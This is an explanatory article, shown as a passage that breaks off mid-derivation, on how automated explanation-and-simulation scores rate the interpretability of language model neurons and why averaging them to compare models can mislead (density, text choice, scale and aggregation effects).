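# Automated explanation-and-simulation scores for comparing language model neurons

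## Neurons in a language model and why their interpretability is scored

Automated explanation-and-simulation scoring measures how well a short verbal description captures the behaviour of a single neuron in a language model. One language model writes the description after reading text that activates the neuron. A language model then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activity on text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) and released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Researchers have averaged the scores of many neurons to get a single number for a whole model, and have used it to argue that one model is easier to understand than another.

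### The neuron and its activation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each position separately. At every position the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

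A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer. At each token it multiplies the numbers in the residual stream, after a normalising step, by its own input weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. This sum then goes through the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function that is the same for every neuron in the layer. ReLU, the simplest one in common use, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. GELU, the one in GPT-2, is a smoothed version that lets small negative values through. What comes out is the neuron's activation at that token. With x for the normalised residual stream, w for the input weights, b for the constant and σ for the activation function:

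a = σ(w · x + b)

The layer then multiplies a by the neuron's output weights, a list as long as the residual stream, and adds the product to the stream. The neuron affects the rest of the model only through this addition.

In many recent models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies the activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other, so its output can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies such a model but still takes the neuron's activation after the nonlinearity, as Gurnee and colleagues do.

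A neuron has one activation per token, so a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand numbers for it. Interpreting the neuron means finding a pattern in those numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear one in Pythia-70M, a small open model with about 12,000 neurons. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the language of sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, using the activations of only a few neurons or just one. One neuron was active on French and nearly inactive on everything else. When the researchers fixed its activation at zero, the model's loss (the penalty for assigning low probability to the token that comes next) rose by an average of 8% on French sequences and barely changed on other text.

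Saying that this neuron responds to French means that the text is usually French when the neuron is active, and that the neuron is usually active when the text is French. This describes only which inputs go with high activations. To find out whether the model uses the neuron for anything, the researchers had to switch it off.

Even here the description is only approximately right, because the neuron also fires on French names in non-French text. Gurnee and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, because a random sample of text would not contain a sufficiently rare second trigger.

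A single neuron is more likely to be meaningful than a single coordinate of the residual stream, which generally isn't. One could mix all the residual stream's coordinates with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights that read from it, and the model would compute exactly what it did before, so no coordinate there is special. This doesn't work for neurons, because the activation function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. It makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Since the activation function creates this basis, changing that function is an obvious way to try to make neurons easier to interpret.

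### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons, unlike the French one, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. For example, in a small one-layer model trained for *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons are easy to mistake for neurons that respond to only one thing. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the second layer of Pythia-70M that fires on "factors" in "prime factors", on part of "International Coven", and on many other unrelated phrases. Across 10 billion tokens of text, however, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". An explanation based only on those 20 examples would be neat but would miss nearly everything else the neuron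 responds to.

The best-known account of polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a model can give each feature one of these. The features then interfere, because one active feature looks like faint activity in many others. This does little harm when features are rare, since few are active at once and the activation function can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the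 time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Each neuron in such a network takes part in several features, so it is bound to look polysemantic.

Polysemanticity doesn't prove superposition, as Bricken and colleagues and a 2026 review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, both point out. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces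 loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two unrelated contexts, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still did not get cleanly interpretable neurons. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee that making activations sparser will make them readable, so a designer who tries this has to check the resulting neurons.

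Researchers now disagree about how bad the problem is in current models. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic cases in image models, and that design problems and weak tools had made those networks look more tangled than they were. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Tigges and colleagues reach a similar view in another Qwen model, but grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, so a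 neuron that responds to many inputs can still do one thing at a time.

Against this, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. This count measures how many neurons there are to read at once, and each of them could still be perfectly readable. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as "one thing". Cammarata acknowledges that his percentage depends on that choice and on how weak an activation one tries to explain, and I don't see how any measure of a neuron's interpretability could avoid depending on both.

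### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers can look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that researchers train on a language model's activations. The SAE used by Bricken and colleagues converts the MLP layer's 512 activations at one token into a longer list of feature activations (4,096 in the run they study most closely), then uses that list to approximate the original 512. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most feature activations to zero, so a few active features out of thousands describe each token.

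One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron in the model responds specifically to Arabic script; the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. However, the autoencoder only approximates the MLP layer. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides.

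Early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used automated scores to argue that learned features are more interpretable than the units they replace (Bricken and colleagues; *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). More recent results are more favourable to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) examined transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP layer computes. It found that over half of the feature activity in late layers came from features that match an individual neuron.

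### Why people want one number per model

The other response to unreadable neurons is to build a model whose neurons are easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this by replacing the activation function, and had people judge neurons without knowing which model they came from. Anyone who tries a new activation function or training method for the same purpose needs to know whether it worked.

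Reading neurons by hand is too slow to cover more than a small sample. Bricken and colleagues had one annotator rate 162 features and neurons, and described even that as labour-intensive. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. At five minutes a neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work, and would then have to repeat the process for the model being compared. GPT-2 XL is small by present standards, and a designer may want to compare dozens of training runs. OpenAI said it automated the work because reading neurons by hand doesn't scale.

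Once each neuron has an automated score, it is easy to compare models by their average scores, taken over all their neurons or a sample. OpenAI reported in its first announcement of the method that training models with different activation functions had improved their explanation scores. More recently, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a model that keeps only the strongest neuron activations at each token, and evaluates it with a related score, the accuracy of a classification test averaged over 100 neurons. The model scores 0.866, where random guessing would score 0.5. Because this is 43% above the score of an ordinary model with the same loss, the paper concludes that the model's neurons are substantially more interpretable.

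Cammarata, who came up with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, now treats any single "cleanliness" number as a rough guide and advises against optimising it directly. Caution is warranted because a neuron's score depends not only on the neuron but also on the language models that write and test the description, and on the text they work from. Averaging over many neurons doesn't remove a bias that shifts all their scores in the same direction.

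The neurons of model A could score higher on average than those of model B without being more interpretable. The gap could instead come from the strength of the explainer (the language model that writes the descriptions), how often the neurons are active, how deep in the network they are, which texts are used for scoring, or chance.

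## How a neuron is explained, simulated and scored

Bills and colleagues call the model whose neurons they want to understand the subject model, which is usually GPT-2 XL. They used GPT-4 both as the explainer, which writes the explanation, and as the simulator, which predicts activations from it. The two roles ran in separate calls, so the simulator received only the explanation and the new text.

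### From activations to an explanation

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts, each 64 tokens long (perhaps 50 words), and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the method by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), adds that the researchers kept the 20 excerpts on which a neuron was most active. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, reports that giving the explainer the top five excerpts worked best, that adding more made no significant difference, and that including weaker activations lowered the scores.

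Raw activations are decimals whose typical size varies from neuron to neuron. Before showing them to the explainer, Bills and colleagues set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the neuron's strongest activation in the excerpts. This makes the numbers easy to read but discards their absolute size, so one neuron's peak of 0.5 and another's peak of 50 both become 10. The prompt lists the tokens one per line, each followed by a tab and its number.

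*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reproduces a result for neuron 131 in layer 5. GPT-4 explained the neuron as responding to citations, and the neuron's real activations on a passage citing the Testament of Moses match that explanation.

An explainer given only the strongest activations will miss whatever the neuron does at lower levels, as with the Pythia neuron whose top examples were nearly all the same fragment of German. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SAE features. Given the top examples of one feature, the explainer wrote that the feature responds to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given examples from across the whole activation range, it added words like "buff" and the name "Buffy". A language model was 93% accurate at picking out the texts that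 activate the feature when it used the broader explanation, and 74% accurate when it used the narrower one. For another feature, the top examples produced the more accurate explanation, about food and leftovers (89%), while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions, articles and possession (54%).

Explanations written from the wider sample scored higher on average, whereas OpenAI had found that including weaker activations lowered scores. The results may differ because OpenAI mostly tested its explanations on text with very strong activations, while Paulo and colleagues spread their tests evenly over the range of activations. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, had pointed out in July 2024 that explanations should score higher when the explainer's examples resemble the ones in the test. The best way to write an explanation therefore depends partly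 on how one plans to score it.

### Simulating the neuron

The simulator's prompt begins with a few worked examples for other neurons, each with an explanation and a list of activations, and includes a warning that most activations will be 0. The explanation for the neuron being simulated comes next, followed by a new excerpt, again with one token per line, and the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

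Bills and colleagues get the simulator's predictions for a whole 64-token excerpt in a single pass over the prompt, which is faster than having it write out 64 numbers one after another. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so at each "unknown" they can read the probabilities the simulator assigned to 0, 1, and so on up to 10. Because the earlier lines also read "unknown", a mistake at one token doesn't carry over to the next.

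The prediction for a token is the expected value of these numbers:

s = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k)

Here k runs from 0 to 10 and p(k) is the probability of the number k. The division corrects for the probability the simulator puts on tokens that aren't numbers. If the simulator gives 10% to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction is 1.1. If it splits its probability almost entirely and evenly between 0 and 10, the prediction is 5, even though it gives 5 itself very little probability.

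This method needs access to the simulator's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. One alternative is to use a separate prompt for each token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features this way, on 100 texts each, would cost about $18,700 with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as simulator, compared with $3,600 for the single-pass method. Another alternative is to have the simulator copy out the text and write a number beside each token. OpenAI's version of this sets every prediction for an excerpt to 0 if the simulator doesn't copy the text faithfully. The same explanation can therefore get different predictions and a different score depending on which kind of simulator a researcher uses.

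### Computing the score

The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the real and simulated activations. Let aₜ be the real activation at token t, sₜ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their means:

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, around 0 if the two have no linear relationship, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. The simulated values are on a 0 to 10 scale and the real ones are in the neuron's own units, but this difference doesn't affect the score, because a correlation stays the same when either list is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it.

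Suppose that a neuron responds to countries, that its explanation is "names of countries", and that the text is ten tokens long:

| Token | Exports | to | Japan | and | South | Korea | rose | again | last | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The means are 1.4 and 2.0. The numerator is 80, and the two sums under the square root are 80.4 and 102, so r = 80 / √(80.4 × 102) ≈ 0.88.

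Nearly all of the loss in score comes from "South". The simulator treated it as part of a country's name, which is a reasonable reading of the explanation, but this neuron doesn't activate until "Korea". If the simulator had predicted 0 for "South", the score would be 0.998. Predicting 9 instead of 8 for "Japan" barely lowers the score.

Real scores are usually much lower than this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 had the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". The feature with the negative score had the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object", which is so vague that a simulator could apply it to half the words in a sentence.

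A scoring set usually contains ten excerpts, or 640 tokens. Bills and colleagues pool all the tokens and compute a single correlation, rather than averaging a separate one for each excerpt. If a neuron doesn't activate anywhere in an excerpt, the correlation for that excerpt is undefined because all the activations are identical. However, a simulator can raise the pooled score by predicting which excerpts activate the neuron, which tokens do so within an excerpt, or both, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. An explanation such as "legal documents" could do fairly well by marking every word of the right excerpts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) separates the two parts mathematically, and argues that credit for finding the right excerpts is legitimate but that the pooled score doesn't show how much of it there is.

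The formula also breaks down if the simulator predicts the same value everywhere, most often 0. OpenAI's procedure then returns no score at all.

Bills and colleagues also tried ablation scoring. They put the simulated activations into the subject model and measured how much its output changed, but this took too much compute for routine use.

### Random-only and top-and-random scoring

Many neurons are active so rarely that a random sample of text may not test their explanations, even though random text is what they mostly encounter. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. If tokens are treated as independent, a random sample of 640 has a 94% chance of containing none that activate the feature. The real activations would then all be zero, and their correlation with the simulated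 activations would be undefined. A GELU neuron would still get a score, because its activations are hardly ever exactly zero, but the score would reflect small fluctuations that the explanation was not meant to describe.

Top-and-random scoring avoids this problem by mixing five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with five random ones. The strong excerpts ensure that there are activations to predict, and the random ones can reveal that an explanation is too broad. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for using it, which is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does, and a researcher may still want to know how well the method would work if polysemanticity weren't a problem.

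The mixture makes the task easier, because the simulator can get a decent score just by telling very strong activations from near-zero ones. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces bias, but say it reduces the variance of the score and takes little computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* also says that random text would be preferable with a large enough sample. Its features scored significantly lower on random excerpts alone, as OpenAI's had. They still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers, so in this case the choice of text changed the scores more than the ranking.

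Five random excerpts are also a weak check on false alarms. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about "2001", but "2001" is unlikely to appear in 320 tokens of random text, so the explanation would probably still get a perfect score. Using random excerpts alone wouldn't help much unless there were a great many of them.

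The two kinds of score aren't interchangeable, so a model that averages 0.3 on top-and-random scoring may well be no more interpretable than one that averages 0.1 on random-only scoring.

### Variants of the simulation score

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic divided the range of activations, from zero to the maximum, into intervals and sampled from the whole range so that the other meanings of polysemantic neurons would show up. Claude 2 then wrote each explanation from 49 examples: ten from the top interval, two from each of twelve other intervals, five random ones, and ten that showed the most strongly activating tokens in different contexts. Claude 2 also received the output tokens that the feature makes more and less likely, which OpenAI's explainer did not.

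For scoring, Claude predicted activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each, 540 tokens in all. A third of these examples contained the feature's strongest tokens out of context, to test whether an explanation like "the word 'the' in writing about machine learning" has the context right or only the word. Nine tokens are too few to fairly test a neuron that depends on something said two sentences earlier. Claude predicted all 60 examples at once and gave each activation as a whole number from 0 to 9, so the predictions lack the information about uncertainty that an expected value contains.

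Anthropic also used the Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank before correlating. In the example above, the Spearman correlation is 0.86, close to the Pearson value of 0.88. If the simulator had predicted 1 for "South" instead of 5, the Pearson correlation would rise to 0.99, but the Spearman correlation would stay at 0.86 because "South" would still rank third. A small false prediction can therefore lower the Spearman correlation as much as a large one. Bricken and colleagues computed both correlations and found nearly identical distributions and the same overall conclusions.

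They also tried to correct for how they had picked the examples. Each token from a random example has a weight of 1, and each token from an interval has a weight equal to the share of ordinary text on which the feature has an activation of that strength. In principle this is right, because it estimates the score that random-only scoring would give on a much larger sample. But their features were typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to random examples on which the features were inactive. Many features then scored close to zero, and even a tiny rate of false positives gave an explanation a low score. The weighting affected neurons less because they were active more often. On the random examples, 54% of neuron activations were zero on average, compared with 88% for features.

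*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* follows OpenAI's procedure more closely, using 64-token excerpts, the 0 to 10 scale and the Pearson correlation. GPT-4 wrote the explanations from five of the top 20 excerpts, but GPT-3.5 simulated the activations because OpenAI's public service returned probabilities for that model and not for GPT-4. Because GPT-3.5 is a weaker simulator, these scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, even where the rest of the procedure matches.

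A less obvious change required the "random" excerpts to show some variation in the feature's activation. This ensures that each excerpt has something to predict, but it excludes all text on which the feature is inactive. For a rare feature, that is nearly all text, including the text on which an overly broad explanation would wrongly predict activation. The same filter on raw neuron activations would discard many excerpts for a ReLU neuron, whose activation is often exactly zero, but hardly any for a GELU neuron. The same rule would then produce tests of different difficulty for two models with different activation functions.

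### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues observe that when a unit is rarely active, most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. They therefore treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier, which takes much less compute to test than a simulation.

In detection, a language model reads the explanation and five short texts in random order, then marks each text 1 if it should activate the unit and 0 if it shouldn't. For example, if the explanation is about the tight end position in American football, a photo caption about the Patriots' tight end should get a 1, and a phrase about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. To compare ways of writing explanations, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activated each feature (ten from each tenth of its activation distribution) and 100 that didn't.

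Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the language model judges whether the explanation describes the marked tokens. For example, the answer should be 1 when "tight end" is marked, and 0 when "about" and "men" are marked in another football sentence.

Detection can't show whether an explanation picks out the right token, because the language model judges only whole texts. Fuzzing can give a high score to an explanation that describes the right tokens but not the contexts in which they matter. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature's explanation was about verbs that connect a subject with further information, and it scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The language model could match a marked "is" to the description, but nearly any sentence contains such a verb.

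Both scores are accuracies, and guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues confirmed this by assigning random explanations to features, which gave a median score of 0.51 on each test. An accuracy of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than chance, while a correlation of 0.6 is four times the average for GPT-2 XL. Subtracting 0.5 from an accuracy and doubling the result would put chance at 0, but accuracy and correlation would still measure different things.

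Percentage comparisons are also misleading because chance alone gives a score of 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* reports a score of 0.866, which is 43% above the ordinary model's score of about 0.61. But 0.866 is 0.37 above chance, more than three times the ordinary model's margin of 0.11.

The proportion of correctly marked examples in the test also affects the score. In EleutherAI's 2024 version of fuzzing, 50 of the 70 examples had correct marks, so a model that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correctly and incorrectly marked examples, which gives such a model a score of 50%. It also found that its scoring model was very poor at recognising incorrect marks, possibly because the task was too hard. A low fuzzing score can therefore result from a weak scoring model as well as from a bad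 explanation.

Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores, and 0.44 between detection and simulation scores. For some features, even fuzzing and simulation scores differ widely. A feature that responds to web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to tell that marked text belongs to a web address, but much harder to predict which parts of the address the feature fires on.

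With Llama 3.1 70B, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, each less than a fifth of the price of the cheapest simulation. This helps explain why later comparisons often use these two methods, but their scores are on a different scale from OpenAI's.

### From neuron scores to a model-level score

The usual model-level score is a plain average of the neuron scores:

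M = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

The average neuron score for GPT-2 XL with GPT-4's explanations is about 0.15. This could mean that every neuron scores 0.15, or that 15% of neurons have perfect explanations and the rest have useless ones. Anyone who wants to understand the model would much prefer the second.

The share of neurons that score above a threshold describes the high scorers better than the average does. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons out of 307,200, or about 0.3%, with a score of at least 0.8. It interpreted such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of what the neuron does when strongly active. It also said that most of these neurons were not very interesting. A thousand neurons can contribute only about 0.003 to the average, so a training method that doubled their number would barely change it. But the share misses improvements below the threshold.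 If every neuron at 0.1 rose to 0.3, the average would jump and the share above 0.8 wouldn't change.

A third option is to average each layer separately. Atkinson and Feucht, for example, give 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Separate averages show differences between layers that an overall average hides, but it is unclear which layers to compare when two models have different depths. Layer 10 is about a fifth of the way through a 48-layer model and near the end of a 12-layer one. Because scores in GPT-2 XL fall with depth, a study that left out the late layers would report a higher average for the same model.

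Choosing neurons by their past scores can bias a comparison more subtly. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) tested new prompts for the explainer against OpenAI's original one. With GPT-4 as explainer, the original prompt had no advantage on a fully random sample of neurons. It did come out best on a random sample of "interpretable" neurons, but those had been selected for scoring highly with GPT-4 and the same prompt. The same bias would arise if someone picked a model's best-scoring neurons, retrained the model with a new activation function, and checked whether those neurons still scored as well, because part of a high score is luck that wouldn't carry over.

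Studies also leave some units out of the average score. Of the 4,096 features in the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues study most closely, they excluded 168 that never fired and 292 that fired less than once in a million tokens, 11% in total. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* skips any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 excerpts. Such rules are sensible, since there is little to explain in a unit that hardly ever fires, but they can remove a much larger share of one set of units than of another it is compared with. In 10 million tokens of text, Paulo and colleagues found that requiring more than 200 activations would exclude about 30% of the features in a large autoencoder, but only around 10% in a smaller autoencoder for the same model.

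Units for which the simulator predicts a constant also need a scoring rule. Bricken and colleagues give them a score of 0, while OpenAI's procedure produces a missing value that the user has to decide how to handle. If 20 of 100 neurons have constant predictions and the other 80 average 0.25, the model-level score is 0.25 if the 20 are left out and 0.20 if they count as 0, a difference equal to a third of GPT-2 XL's average score.

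Zhang and Wang object to giving every feature equal weight in the average. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation of all features there. In the autoencoders they examined, which each had thousands of features, the ten that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation. They also found that the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest. An equal-weighted average would therefore overstate how readable an autoencoder is to someone tracing what it does on a given text. Averages over neurons are also equally weighted, so a neuron that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that is active in every sentence.

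## What a correlation score rewards

Some properties of the explanation score follow from its formula alone. They matter when comparing models because they can change the score even if the neurons remain just as easy to describe.

### Scale, offset and very large activations

A correlation ignores scale and offset because subtracting the means removes any added constant, and a positive multiplier cancels between the numerator and the denominator. OpenAI's calibration step uses a fitted straight line to convert predictions from the 0 to 10 scale into the neuron's own units. As *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* points out, this step can't affect the score if the line slopes upwards.

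Correlation ignores scale, which is convenient for comparing models because a model doesn't score higher just for having activations that are all ten times larger. But a simulator can also get the sizes badly wrong and still score 1. OpenAI's code (*neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*) therefore has fields for two other measures that depend on size, including the share of variance explained (R²). If one first rescales the predictions with the best-fitting straight line, R² is the square of the correlation. A neuron that scores 0.15, the average for GPT-2 XL, would then have an R² of about 2%.

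Only straight-line changes are harmless. Suppose that a simulator knows exactly when a neuron is active but not how strongly, so it predicts 1 on every active token and 0 elsewhere. If the neuron is rarely active and outputs 0 the rest of the time, the score is approximately

r ≈ 1 / √(1 + κ²)

where κ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations on active tokens, divided by their mean. If those activations follow an exponential distribution, with many weak ones and a few strong ones, κ is 1 and the score is 0.71. Now square every activation, as the squared ReLU function in some transformers does. κ rises to about 2.2 and the score drops to 0.41, even though the neuron fires on the same tokens as before, in the same order of strength.

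Very large activations also dominate the score, because a token's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its distance from the mean. For example, a neuron might output 50 on two tokens out of 640, 5 on forty others, and 0 on the rest. An explanation that covers only the two strongest tokens scores 0.92, while one that covers only the other forty scores 0.39.

How much this matters depends on what the weaker activations do. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured how its accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Language models may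 differ, but in this network an explanation could predict a neuron's highest activations very well and still leave out most of its effect.

### How density changes the score

Take a simpler neuron that is always either on (1) or off (0), and a simulator that also predicts only 1 or 0. Let p be the neuron's activation density. Let h be the hit rate, the share of active tokens on which the simulator predicts 1, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of inactive tokens on which it does so. The simulator then predicts 1 on this share of all tokens:

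s = hp + f(1 − p)

The neuron and the prediction are both 1 on a share hp of tokens. If they had nothing to do with each other, that share would be ps, and the covariance is the difference between the two. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), so the correlation is

r = (hp − ps) / √[p(1 − p) · s(1 − s)]

Suppose that the simulator catches 80% of active tokens and raises a false alarm on 1% of inactive ones. Only the density differs between the rows of this table:

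| Density | Share of predicted 1s that are correct | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 45% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.79 |
| 20% | 95% | 0.85 |

At a density of 0.1%, 100,000 tokens contain 100 active ones. The simulator finds 80 of them but also raises 999 false alarms. At 5%, it finds 4,000 of 5,000 active tokens and raises 950 false alarms. It recognises the pattern equally well in both cases, finding 80% of active tokens and wrongly flagging 1% of inactive ones, but at the lower density there are far more inactive tokens for each active one.

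Statisticians call the correlation between two on/off variables the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows how it depends on prevalence, which here is the density. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) shows that when inactive tokens vastly outnumber everything else, the correlation approaches √(precision × recall). Precision is the share of predicted 1s that are correct, and recall is the hit rate. At a density of 0.1%, precision is 0.074 and recall is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.24, because low precision reduces the score despite the good recall.

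These figures are illustrative. Real activations vary in strength, and the false-alarm rate may fall below 1% for neurons that fire less often, because an explanation of a rare pattern should usually match fewer tokens by accident. If the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.02% as the density falls from 5% to 0.1%, the correlation stays at about 0.8 and the density effect disappears. The effect exists only to the extent that some errors don't shrink with density, for example because the simulator misjudges a few tokens in every excerpt whatever the explanation.

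### The choice of texts changes the density

The formula uses the neuron's density in the scored texts, which can be very different from its density in ordinary text. Besides random-only and top-and-random scoring, the protocol in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) allows scoring on strongly activating excerpts alone. Suppose the neuron with a density of 0.1% is active on two tokens in each of its strongest 64-token excerpts. Five of these excerpts and five random ones contain about ten active tokens in 640, a density of 1.6%. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, the neuron scores 0.24 on a large random sample, 0.67 on this mixture and 0.75 on the strong excerpts alone.

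The mixture raises the scores of common neurons much less. If the neuron with a density of 5% is active on six tokens in each strong excerpt, its score rises only from 0.79 to 0.82. The gap between the two neurons' scores shrinks from 0.55 to 0.15.

The ranking of two neurons can even reverse between random text and the mixture. Suppose the rare neuron responds to an uncommon script and is active on half the tokens in its strongest excerpts, while a common neuron is active on half of all tokens and on 90% of those in its strongest excerpts. On random text, the common neuron scores higher, 0.80 to 0.24. On the mixture, the rare neuron scores higher, 0.84 to 0.73, because the common neuron is now active most of the time and the 20% of active tokens that the simulator misses lower its score more than they did on random text.

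An experiment in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* is consistent with this. Its simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The experiment used windows of 17 and 64 tokens around the same occurrences of 43 SAE features, and Jev's average score was 0.084 higher on the short windows. A short window around an active token has a higher density than a long one, but it also gives the simulator less context, so density may not be the whole explanation.

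### Telling texts apart and telling tokens apart

The pooled score mixes credit for finding the right texts with credit for finding the right tokens within them, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* gives the exact split. Write each activation as the average for its text plus the token's deviation from that average. The deviations within a text add up to zero, so every product of an average with a deviation cancels out over the text. The covariance is then the sum of a part from the deviations and a part from the averages, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

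r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

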